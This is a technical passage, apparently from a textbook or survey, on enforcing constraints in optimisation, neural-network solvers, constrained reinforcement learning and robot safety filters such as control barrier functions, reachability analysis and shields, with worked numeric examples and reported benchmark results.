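Their own method draws the repaired value at random from a distribution that depends on how far the child lies outside the boundary. The probability is highest at the boundary and falls towards the parent, more slowly for larger violations. With the setting they recommend, half of the repaired values would be above about 0.84 for a child at 1.3, and above about 0.988 for a child at 1.01.

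Projection repairs a candidate by moving it to the nearest feasible point. In the running example that point is also the constrained optimum, but this is not always so. With the objective 4(x−2)² + (y−2)² and the constraint x + y ≤ 2, the unconstrained optimum is (2, 2). The nearest feasible point is (1, 1), where the objective is 5, but the best feasible point is (1.6, 0.4), where it is 3.2. The two differ because moving x away from 2 raises the objective four times as much as moving y the same distance, and projection does not account for this. To do well, a system that relies on projection has to allow for its effect when choosing proposals.

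### Neural networks as solvers

Some organisations need to solve nearly the same problem repeatedly. A grid operator, for example, must decide how much each generator should produce whenever demand changes. Instead of running a solver each time, researchers train a neural network to output a solution directly from the changing data, such as demand.

The obvious way to handle the constraints is to add a quadratic penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A quadratic penalty leaves even a perfect minimiser slightly outside the permitted region. In *FSNet*, Nguyen and Donti (2025) attribute infeasible outputs to imperfect training, limits on what the network can represent, and errors on problems not seen in training. Equality constraints are most affected, because an error in almost any direction violates them.

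*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) proposed an early remedy with two steps, completion and correction. Suppose the constraints are x + y = 3 and x ≤ 1. The network outputs only x, say 1.4, and completion calculates y = 1.6 from the equation. Correction then reduces the squared violation of the inequality by gradient descent, recalculating y at each step so that the equation still holds. With a step size of 0.25, x falls to 1.2, then 1.1, and is about 1.0004 after ten steps. The answer approaches the limit from outside, and the remaining violation depends on the number of steps.

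Training includes both steps, so the network learns to make proposals that are good after correction. Donti and colleagues tested DC3 on problems with a quadratic objective, 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. The table gives averages over 833 test problems, and a lower objective value is better.

| Method | Objective value | Largest equality violation | Largest inequality violation |
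|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −15.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network with a penalty in its loss | −12.57 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| DC3 | −13.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DC3, correction only after training | −1.39 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| DC3, no penalty in its loss | −21.84 | 0.00 | 23.83 |

DC3 satisfied the constraints to two decimal places, but its objective value was on average about 10% worse than the solver's. Adding the correction only after training worsened the objective far more, as one would expect if the network had not adapted to the correction during training.

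DC3 still includes a penalty in its loss, and when the penalty was removed, the objective value fell to −21.84. No feasible solution can do better than −15.05 on average, so the improvement came entirely from breaking the inequalities. This probably happened because the correction runs for only ten steps, and a network trained only on the objective can place its proposals too far outside the feasible region for ten steps to bring them back. The experiment specified the constraints correctly but failed to enforce them.

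DC3's results on a model of a 57-node power grid were closer to the optimum. Donti and colleagues report that it was about ten times as fast as a conventional solver. On 97 of 100 test problems, its objective value was on average 0.22% worse than the solver's. On the other three it was up to 5.51% better, which the researchers attribute to slight constraint violations.

FSNet replaces completion and correction with a single step. The network outputs values for all the variables, and a standard minimiser then adjusts them to reduce the sum of the squared violations until it is nearly zero. If the network outputs x = 1.4 and y = 1.9 in the small example, the equation is off by 0.3 and the inequality by 0.4, so the sum starts at 0.25. The training loss combines the objective value after this step with the squared distance between the network's output and the corrected solution, which pushes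 the network towards values that need little correction.

Nguyen and Donti prove that the violation shrinks exponentially fast if a feasible point exists and the sum of squares meets certain conditions. One condition is that its slope cannot be zero while any violation remains, which rules out places where the minimiser could get stuck. FSNet also performed well on test problems that do not meet the conditions. In practice the step stops at a small threshold, so the solutions are very nearly, but not exactly, feasible.

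A network trained with a penalty violated the equality constraints by an average total of 0.219 per problem on 2,000 convex quadratic problems with 100 variables each. Adjusting the penalty weight during training made almost no difference, at 0.221. FSNet reduced the total to 0.00013, about the error that the 2006 benchmark suite allows on a single equation, and its objective values were 0.015% worse than the solver's. The penalty-trained network's objective values were slightly better than the true optimum on average, which is possible only because its solutions were infeasible.

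FSNet also depended on including the correction in training. When Nguyen and Donti ran the correction step during training but left it out of the gradient calculation, solutions remained nearly feasible, but objective values on the same quadratic problems were about 14% worse than the solver's. Letting the gradient pass through just the first ten iterations restored the original quality.

In the same comparison, DC3 satisfied the equality constraints but violated the inequality constraints by a total of 0.133 per problem, although Donti and colleagues had reported almost no violation on similar problems. Nguyen and Donti found that DC3 was sensitive to the size of its correction steps. Very small steps barely reduced the violations, larger steps reduced them substantially, and still larger steps made the procedure diverge. The difference between the two methods may therefore be partly due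 to how each was tuned.

FSNet's speed advantage on these problems depends on solving many of them at once. On a graphics processor, it solved all 2,000 problems together in 0.12 seconds, while the conventional solver took 3.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. When the problems were solved one at a time, FSNet took 180 seconds and the conventional solver took 140.

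## Constrained reinforcement learning

In the examples so far, a formula gives the amount by which a candidate violates each constraint. Most policies have no such formula, because the violation depends on where the policy's actions lead, which is partly random. A learner therefore has to run the policy repeatedly and estimate the violation from the results.

### The constrained Markov decision process

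A CMDP specifies the states, the actions, the reward and cost at each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An episode is one run of the task, and its return is its total reward. The aim is to find a policy π that maximises the expected return J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) is the expected total cost and d is the budget.

Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 identical crossings in each episode. At each one, a detour gives a reward of 1 and no safety cost, while a shortcut gives a reward of 2 and a safety cost of 0.5. Always taking the shortcut gives a total reward of 200 and a total safety cost of 50. If the safety cost is limited to 25 per episode and the robot treats every crossing alike, its best policy is to take the shortcut with probability one half, which gives a reward of 150 and a safety cost of 25 on average. This policy lies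 on the feasibility boundary because its average safety cost equals the limit.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal policies for a constrained problem are often all random, whereas an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. This causes problems for the most common training method.

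### The Lagrangian loop

The Lagrangian method trains the policy to maximise reward minus λ times cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier λ as a learned price of constraint violation. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the episode costs to estimate J_C.
3. Replace λ with λ + α(J_C − d), or with zero if that is negative. The step size α sets how fast the price reacts.
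4. Update the policy with a standard learning algorithm, using the new price.

In the robot example, a shortcut is worth 2 − 0.5λ and a detour is worth 1, so shortcuts are better whenever λ is below 2. Suppose α is 0.03, λ starts at zero, and the robot immediately learns the best policy for each value of λ. Each batch has a cost of 50, which is 25 over budget, so λ rises by 0.75 each time. After three batches λ is 2.25, and the robot switches to detours everywhere. The next batch has zero cost, so λ falls to 1.5 and the robot returns to shortcuts. This cycle repeats until training ends. A smaller α keeps λ closer to 2, but the cost per batch still jumps between 50 and zero.

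Real policies take time to learn, which adds overshoot. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues simulated an agent that had to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions. After about 382,000 rounds, the multiplier for one region passed the value at which the best policy changes, but the agent's policy changed only after about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, so the agent fell further short of its requirement. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes the usual pattern as unsafe behaviour while the multiplier is too small, followed by excessive caution once it has grown too large.

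Several groups have changed the update to damp these swings. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the ordinary multiplier acts like an integral controller. It adds up past excesses, so it stays high for a while after the excess has ended. They added two terms, one that responds to the current excess and one that responds to how fast the cost is changing. CSPO adds a push towards safety only while the policy is over budget, and makes the push gentler where cost changes steeply with the policy's parameters.

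### Zero duality gap and the last policy

For any multiplier λ, the loop's policy step maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d). Every permitted policy has J_C ≤ d, so this maximum is at least as high as the best permitted return. For the robot, it is 175 at λ = 1, 150 at λ = 2 and 175 at λ = 3. The lowest of these upper bounds, 150, equals the best permitted return, so the difference between the two, called the duality gap, is zero.

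*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for CMDPs in general, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. The result is surprising because the problem is not convex in the policy. The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. For any two policies, some third policy has shares that are the average of theirs. Return and cost are both weighted sums of the shares, so the problem is a linear program in the shares.

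The theorem has limits. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a duality gap appears when the policy has to work for a range of possible transition probabilities. Using a neural network to represent the policy also introduces a gap, but it is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use cannot, because they output only an average action and sometimes a variance.

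Even when the gap is exactly zero, finding the right multiplier does not ensure that the loop ends with the right policy. At λ = 2, a shortcut and a detour are worth the same to the robot, so every policy achieves the value of 150, including the one that always takes the shortcut and has a constraint cost of 50.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, who proved the 2019 theorem, made this point themselves two years later. In the example with two regions, the agent should otherwise spend as much time as possible at a base between them. They showed that almost any choice of multipliers leads the agent either to return to the base at every opportunity or to stay in one region forever. With the one remaining choice, all policies score equally. They concluded that stopping the loop at an arbitrary round does not guarantee a policy that is close to optimal. The stronger claim still appears in *Constrained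 Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026), which states that the Lagrangian approach is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy because the gap is zero.

The usual guarantee covers the average over all the policies from training. In the robot's case, half of the later rounds have a cost of 50 and half have a cost of zero, which averages 25. Using this guarantee requires storing every policy and drawing one at random for each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that any single policy drawn may violate the constraints badly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead propose continuing to update the multiplier after deployment and letting it steer the policy. The long-run average then meets the constraints, although the agent still alternates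 between extremes.

### Making the last policy converge

Lu and colleagues make the final policy converge by adding a bonus for randomness, a method called entropy regularisation. Suppose the bonus has a weight of 0.1 at each of the robot's crossings. The best probability of taking the shortcut is 73% at λ = 1.8, 50% at λ = 2 and 27% at λ = 2.2. Each value of λ now has exactly one best policy, which changes only slightly when λ changes slightly. If λ is lowered when cost is under budget and raised when cost is over, it can therefore settle at 2, where the robot takes the shortcut half the time. In larger problems the bonus can shift the answer, so its weight has to be small.

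One version of the method nearly solves the policy problem before each change to the multiplier. A second version starts from a good policy and takes one policy step before each change, as the ordinary loop does. Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best permitted return and exceeds no constraint by more than ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the number of policy updates grows as 1/ε² for the first version and 1/ε^3.5 for the second, so halving the error multiplies it by 4 or by about 11. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, from the same group earlier in 2026, proves a similar guarantee with a bound that grows 64-fold when the error is halved.

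On a test problem with two actions, the standard method oscillated and the new one converged. The proofs cover simple log-linear policies and problems small enough to list every state, but not the deep networks that most robot controllers use.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents CPO, a method that avoids a slowly adjusting multiplier by solving a small constrained problem at every update. CPO uses data collected with the current policy to estimate how nearby policies would change the return and the cost. It then picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those that keep the predicted cost within the budget and stay within a "trust region" around the current policy. It measures the distance between policies by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities they give to each action. According to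 *TRC* (2023), CPO makes this problem quick to solve by approximating the return and cost with linear functions and the KL divergence with a quadratic.

If the robot takes 30% of the shortcuts and the trust region allows changes of up to ten percentage points, CPO moves to 40%, then to 50%, and stays there because the expected cost at 60% would be 30, which is over the budget. CPO's prediction of that cost has no error here because the robot's expected cost is exactly linear in the percentage of shortcuts taken. In most tasks the prediction comes from samples and is accurate only close to the current policy. Achiam and colleagues therefore prove a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget, but they don't guarantee that it will stay within it. Belouadah and colleagues add that such methods need computationally heavy matrix calculations and that simpler methods often perform as well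 on benchmarks.

### What a budget on the mean permits

All of these methods limit the average cost over episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026, preprint) illustrates how a policy can meet such a limit while far exceeding it in some episodes. A policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has a mean cost of 10. This is well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

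To measure this, they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. In their example it is 100. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is also within the budget. Since costs cannot be negative, the worst tenth can average at most ten times the mean. A mean budget of 25 therefore allows a CVaR of 250 if every other episode costs nothing.

Policies with the same mean cost can differ widely in the tail. If the robot decides at random at each crossing, about 95% of its episodes have a cost between 20 and 30, and the worst tenth average about 29. If it picks one of the two extreme policies at random for each episode, the worst tenth each have a cost of 50.

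If the robot kept count, it could do better than either by taking the first 50 shortcuts and then only detours, which earns 150 and costs exactly 25 in every episode. Budget-as-state methods make this possible by adding the remaining budget to what the policy observes. In *Saute RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), the remaining budget falls with each cost, and once it is negative, the learner receives a penalty in place of the task reward. The penalty is infinite in theory, so that going over budget is never worthwhile, but an implementation has to use a finite one. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses accumulated cost in a similar way to enforce limits on the mean cost, the chance of a violation or CVaR.

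Sootla and colleagues reported large improvements on a simulated driving task called Car Goal. During training, the mean cost was 0.22 with their method and 16.75 with CPO. At least 99% of episodes had zero cost with their method, while the worst 1% under CPO had costs of at least 73. Their method's task score was 2.81, close to the 2.96 of a policy trained without constraints. They also tested the method of Stooke and colleagues, but even after considerable tuning they found no significant difference between it and an ordinary Lagrangian method.

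### Tail costs in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Three of the algorithms combine the Lagrangian loop with a standard learner (SAC, TRPO or PPO). The other two are CPO and FOCOPS, which also limits expected cost. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, each violation adds to the cost, and the budget is 25. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the results over the available training runs.

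| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
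| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The worst tenth had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. There were only 25 training runs, and the 18.2 figure comes from just one of them. Without that run, the highest figure is 14.1, from two runs. Only PointGoal1 had results for all five algorithms.

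Eight of the nine combinations also missed the mean budget, most of them by a factor of about two or more. Oscillation is unlikely to explain all of this, because it should leave some final policies below the budget. The evaluation may have contributed, because it used each policy's average action instead of sampling actions. A policy that meets its budget when its actions are sampled may miss it when it always takes the average action.

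Tetteh and Fleming next tried four stricter approaches, in 38 runs with one run per configuration:

- Feasibility gating (13 runs) predicts whether a violation is coming. In one version, the policy pursues reward where the prediction is favourable and avoids violations elsewhere.
- Budget as state (4 runs) follows Sootla and colleagues.
- A tail-driven Lagrangian (12 runs) adjusts the multiplier according to the high costs among the last ten training episodes. A tenth of ten episodes is one episode, so this signal is noisy.
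- A quantile critic (9 runs) predicts the spread of future costs for each action and penalises the upper end.

None of them worked. As the weight on cost increased, return fell towards zero, but the cost for the worst tenth stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, which would explain the lost return but not the remaining cost. A robot that stood still on PointGoal1 would presumably incur little cost, so tail-safe policies with low returns probably exist and training failed to find them.

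The failure of budget as state contrasts with the near-zero costs on Car Goal. The two studies used different tasks and settings, and four single runs are too few to tell whether the method or its tuning caused the failure.

### Success on locomotion

Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with exploration that favours promising actions. It did much better on four locomotion tasks than on four navigation tasks. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated body has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit, and each step over the limit costs 1. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d, where the fifth narrowly missed at 28.3. On HalfCheetah it had a return of 2,868 and no cost, while SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 3,255 but a mean cost of 308. On the navigation tasks, OQ-SAC was never tail-safe on average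 and its return was low.

OQ-SAC's special features do not seem to explain its success. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, it remained tail-safe when it penalised mean cost instead of the tail, and also when it explored normally. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on both tasks in single runs with a training budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25. OQ-SAC also uses a fixed multiplier chosen separately for each task, so it is in effect a penalty method whose results depend partly on that choice.

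Tetteh and Fleming propose that a learner can control the tail if episodes that are both safe and productive occur often. Every HalfCheetah episode they examined under OQ-SAC stayed within budget, and the median return was 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and productive. But every task with a controlled tail was a locomotion task, so something else about locomotion tasks could be the cause.

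They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one run for each setting. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 41, 82 and 177 respectively. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget, yet the worst tenth had an average cost of 116 and the return was slightly negative. The worst tenth was over budget even with one hazard, so crowding cannot be the whole problem. The multiplier was fixed at 0.06 throughout, so the penalty per unit of cost did not increase when costs were too high.

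### Missing a budget and exploiting it

In most of the navigation results, training failed to enforce the constraint. The policies exceeded the mean budget of 25, and better training could in principle correct that without changing the constraint.

CPO met the mean budget on PointGoal1, but its worst episodes had high costs. If the true constraint is that the worst episodes must also stay within 25 on average, CPO satisfied the enforced constraint while violating the true one. But exploitation also requires a gain on the objective, and CPO had the lowest return on that task. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC had a mean cost of 20 and a worst-tenth cost of 204, so nearly all of its cost came from one episode in ten, and its return was about zero. These results show that a policy can meet a mean budget even when its worst episodes have very high costs, but not that any policy achieved a higher return as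 a result.

Low cost can also come from inactivity. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), Tetteh and Fleming added feedback from an image-recognition model to PPO-Lagrangian in a driving simulator. In the hardest setting, the share of episodes costing over four times the budget fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but the share with zero cost and a very low return rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. A car that barely moves satisfies both the enforced constraint and the true one, so it performs poorly without exploiting any gap between them.

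An optimiser would instead exploit a mean budget by concentrating the cost on a few days. Suppose the delivery robot's shortcuts have no cost on nine days out of ten, but each has a cost of 2.5 on the tenth, when the streets are crowded. Taking every shortcut every day gives an average return of 200 and a mean cost of 25, because the cost is 250 on each crowded day. If the cost on crowded days must also stay within 25, the robot can take only ten shortcuts on those days, and its average return falls to 191. The mean budget therefore lets the robot gain 9 in average return by incurring ten times the intended cost on crowded days.

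## Safety filters

A system can meet a limit averaged over many runs even if some of those runs go badly. A safety filter checks every action before the system carries it out, so it can prevent violations in individual runs. Because the filter needs only the proposed action and the current state, it works with a trained policy, a hand-written controller or a human operator.

The safe set contains the states from which a system can keep satisfying the constraint indefinitely. If an action would take the system out of this set, a switching filter replaces the action with one from a fallback policy. Other filters change the action only as much as needed to keep the system in the set. The main difficulty is finding the safe set.

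### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h gives every state a number, which is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast that number may fall:

ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive gain. The condition allows h to fall quickly deep inside the safe set, where h is large, but not at all at the boundary, where h is zero, so the system cannot leave the set. A function qualifies only if, at every state in the safe set, some available control satisfies the condition.

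Suppose a robot at position x sets its speed u directly and must stay at or below x = 1. The barrier function can be h = 1 − x, which falls at the rate u. With a gain of 2, the condition becomes u ≤ 2(1−x). If the robot starts at x = 0 and always proposes a speed of 1, the filter leaves the proposal unchanged until x = 0.5. After that, it reduces the speed to 2(1−x), which is 0.2 at x = 0.9 and 0.02 at x = 0.99. The robot approaches 1 but never crosses it. With a gain of 10, the filter would leave the proposal unchanged until x = 0.9 and then brake more sharply.

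The filter finds the smallest correction by solving a quadratic program that minimises the squared distance between the executed and proposed controls, subject to the barrier condition. When the control enters the dynamics linearly, this condition is linear in the control, so the program is easy to solve. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that gives the solution directly when there is one constraint. If a is the gradient of h and b = −αh, a proposed velocity v is acceptable when a·v ≥ b. Otherwise the filter adds (b − a·v)a/‖a‖² to v. For a robot on a plane at x = 0.9, with a wall at x = 1 and a gain of α = 2, the filter changes a proposed velocity of (1, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.5), which slows the movement towards the wall and leaves the movement along it unchanged.

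The condition assumes continuous control, but a computer updates the action at intervals. If the robot in the first example is at x = 0.5 and holds the permitted speed of 1 for 0.6 seconds, it ends at 1.1. With a straight limit like this one, the robot cannot overshoot if the gain times the time step is at most 1. For curved limits, Yang and colleagues prove that the possible overshoot goes to zero as the time step shrinks, and they consider steps of up to 0.01 seconds typical for simulations.

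### Reachability analysis

The first example is easy because the robot can stop instantly. Most machines cannot, so their safe sets have to allow for braking distance. Suppose a cart moves along numbered positions and must not pass position 10. At each step its speed can change by at most 1, and it then moves forward by the new speed. At position 5 with a speed of 4, the cart is within the limit but can no longer stop in time, because braking as hard as possible takes it to 8, 10 and then 11. From position 4 at the same speed, it could stop at exactly 10.

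Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis makes this calculation for every state. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, give the equation for systems that move in steps:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}

The margin ℓ(s) is the current distance to the limit, which is 10 minus the position in the cart example, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. The value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A computer can find V by starting with V = ℓ and applying the equation repeatedly until V stops changing. For the cart at position 5 with a speed of 4, the value goes from 5 to 2, then 0, then −1, where it stays.

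The states with a value of zero or more form the largest possible safe set. A filter can switch to the fallback policy when a proposal would make the value negative, or it can use V as a barrier function and make smaller corrections earlier. The drawback is that computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 points for the cart's position and speed, but a trillion for a system with six variables.

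### Predictive filters and shields

A predictive filter plans at each step instead of computing the whole safe set in advance. It looks for a plan that begins with an action as close as possible to the proposed one and ends in a state already known to be safe, such as standing still within the limit. The system carries out the first action, and the filter plans again. If the filter finds no new plan, the system follows the rest of the old one.

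Suppose the cart is at position 3 with a speed of 3, and the policy's proposed action is to accelerate. Accelerating would take the cart to position 7 with a speed of 4, too fast to stop in time. If it keeps its speed instead, it moves to 6 and can still stop at 9, so the filter holds the speed at 3. The drawback is that the filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, fast enough for the system to use the answer.

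A shield is a filter for a system with a finite number of states and actions. To build one, a program starts with all the states that satisfy the constraint and removes any state in which every action could lead to a violation or to a state it has already removed. It repeats this until it can remove no more states, and those that remain form the safe set. In each state, the shield permits only the actions that are certain to keep the system in that set. For the cart at position 3 with a speed of 3, it would forbid accelerating but allow braking or holding the speed.

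A shield can also enforce rules about the order of events, such as requiring a lift's doors to close before it moves, if the model's states record enough of the history. But each new variable multiplies the number of states, as in reachability analysis.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees depend on a model of the system. If the cart's brakes worked only on every second step, any barrier function, reachability calculation, predictive filter or shield based on the original model would let it go too fast. Yang and colleagues prove their result for a point whose velocity the controller sets directly, which a walking robot only approximates.

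The filter also needs an accurate measurement of the current state. In the first example, a sensor that reads 0.05 too low would let the robot approach 1.05 instead of 1.

Disturbances are harder to specify. The usual robust approach assumes a limit on the disturbance at each instant and protects against the worst case. Suppose the cart's brakes can fail on any step, leaving its speed unchanged. In the worst case, they fail on every step, so no cart moving forwards is safe. If they can fail only once in total, a cart at position 0 with a speed of 4 can still stop at 10.

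In *LEAP-CBF*, Yu and Fan (2026) build a filter on this second kind of assumption. They define the value of a state as the smallest total effort a disturbance would need to cause a failure while a fixed fallback policy is in control. If the fallback is to brake and each brake failure counts as one unit of effort, a cart with a speed of 4 has a value of 2 at position 0, 1 at position 4 and 0 at position 5. They prove that a system starting from a state with a value of at least D stays safe if the disturbance's total effort remains below D, however unevenly it is spread over time.

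So and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second that had to cross a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 metres per second. An adversary could briefly push an agent towards the robot. Filters that assumed a small limit on the push at each instant gave too little protection, and filters that assumed a large limit restricted the robot's progress. Their filter had a better trade-off between collisions and completed crossings than any of these filters.

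In another test, six simulated vehicles swapped places while their accelerations lagged behind the commands, which had not happened in training. The new filter again had the best trade-off. A filter with a limit at each instant coped with moderate lags but did much worse with longer ones. The proven guarantee does not cover these results, because the proof applies to exact values and the filter uses a neural network's approximations.

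### Unwanted resting points

Even with a perfect model, a filter guarantees only that the system satisfies the constraint, not that it finishes its task. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a controller that always reaches its target without a filter can get stuck, circle forever or drift away without limit once a filter corrects it.

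Suppose a robot at (x, y) heads for the origin with velocity (−x, −y), and a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (2, 0). At (3, 0), this velocity points straight into the obstacle. The smallest correction that avoids a collision cancels the whole velocity, so the robot stops there permanently. This resting point is unstable, because a robot slightly to one side of it slides around the obstacle and reaches the origin.

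If the velocity is (−x, −5y) instead, the resting point becomes stable. The controller now corrects sideways deviations so strongly that it pulls the robot back behind the obstacle. A robot at the obstacle's edge within 60 degrees of (3, 0), measured from the obstacle's centre, slides to that point and stays there. Without the obstacle, either controller would bring the robot to the origin from any starting point.

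Chen and colleagues therefore tune the controller and the filter together. They adjust the controller's gains, the barrier's gain α and the weights that determine which correction counts as smallest, to bring simulated trajectories close to the target. Every update must also leave the controller able to reach the target without the filter. They cannot remove every resting point. With a linear controller and one round obstacle, the best possible outcome is a single unstable resting point.

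In a test with one obstacle, tuning removed the stable resting point, and all the simulated trajectories reached the target. A harder test, with five elliptical obstacles in a box, had three stable resting points and one unstable one before tuning. Afterwards, only unstable ones remained. Both tests were simulations of a point on a plane, so they don't show how well the method would work on a machine with momentum.

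### Policies trained with a filter

A filter can also protect a system while its policy is learning, but the policy may come to depend on it. Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained policies with only a filter, only a penalty for unsafe proposals, both, or neither. The penalty depended on how badly a proposal broke the barrier condition and how much the filter would have to change the proposal. The table gives the percentage of successes in 1,000 random test environments.

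| Training | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9 |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4 |

The policy trained with only a filter did almost perfectly while the filter was on. With the filter off, its success rate dropped to 38.7%, lower than that of the policy trained without one. During training, the robot carried out the corrected action, so an unsafe proposal received the same reward as the safe action that replaced it, and training did not discourage unsafe proposals.

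Most of the improvement without a filter came from the penalty. Adding the filter to the penalty during training raised the success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, which could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger when the robot's movement was randomly disturbed, with a success rate of 91.7% for the filter and penalty together and 87.6% for the penalty alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training and made learning faster.

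Yang and colleagues wanted to drop the filter after training because noisy position estimates make it hard to run on a real humanoid robot. Their robot avoided obstacles even when its operator steered it towards them, and it climbed steps 0.3 metres high. A policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet on those steps. But in the simulation, removing the filter from the policy trained with both the filter and the barrier terms raised the failure rate from 1% to about 7%, so keeping a filter is safer if it can run reliably on the robot.

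### Barrier functions learned from data

For many tasks, nobody can write down the barrier function that the filter needs. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) trains a neural network to act as the barrier function, using recorded trajectories with each state labelled safe or unsafe. Training pushes the network's output above zero on safe states and below zero on unsafe ones. It also pushes the network to satisfy the barrier condition for recorded actions that led to safe states and to violate it for those that led to unsafe ones.

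The recordings contain little information about the correct output in states they do not include, and a filter tends to lead the system into such states because it changes the actions. When the filter makes the smallest sufficient correction, the executed action also lies exactly on the boundary of what the network accepts, which leaves no margin if the network is too lenient.

Tabbara and Sibai train the network to be conservative about unfamiliar states. For each recorded safe state, they sample random actions, use a learned model to predict where these would lead, and lower the network's output at the predicted states, especially where it is highest. The rest of the training keeps the output high at the safe states in the data, so the filter favours those states.

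One study compared plain and conservative filters on a navigation task with one obstacle. When the filter received the robot's coordinates, both versions eliminated collisions. When it received images instead, the plain version was much less reliable. The table gives averages for two controllers trained to imitate the recordings, with 50 runs each.

| Filter | Collisions (%) | Reached the goal (%) |
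|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 95 |
| Plain neural barrier | 11 | 73 |
| Conservative neural barrier | 0 | 90 |

With a third, hand-written controller, collisions occurred in 20% of runs using the plain filter and 4% using the conservative one. This controller also reached the goal more often with the conservative filter, but in only 58% of runs, compared with 34% with the plain one.

A learned filter can also make a system less safe. Tabbara and Sibai tested five controllers on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit. The average cost, which counts as safe below 1, was 1.49 without a filter, 2.34 with the plain filter and 0.59 with the conservative one. The increase with the plain filter came from only two of the five controllers, whose results varied widely between trained filters. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the filter may have led the swimmer further from the recorded data.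 On a similar task with a hopping robot, the plain filter reduced the average cost from 0.74 to 0.39 and the conservative one to 0.31. The researchers give no formal guarantee for either filter.

### Latent safety filters

Some constraints are hard to express in terms of a robot's position and speed. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Their filter uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action would change it. People label images as showing a spill or not, and a second network learns the margin ℓ from those labels. Reinforcement learning then approximates the reachability values from outcomes the world model predicts.

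Nakamura and colleagues identify two weaknesses in earlier filters of this kind. The first is that when a network is trained to separate spills from non-spills, its output jumps at the point of failure and barely changes elsewhere. Most actions therefore get similar values until failure is close, and the filter cannot identify which small correction would help. To address this, they add a penalty during training that keeps the slope of the margin moderate between safe and failed examples.

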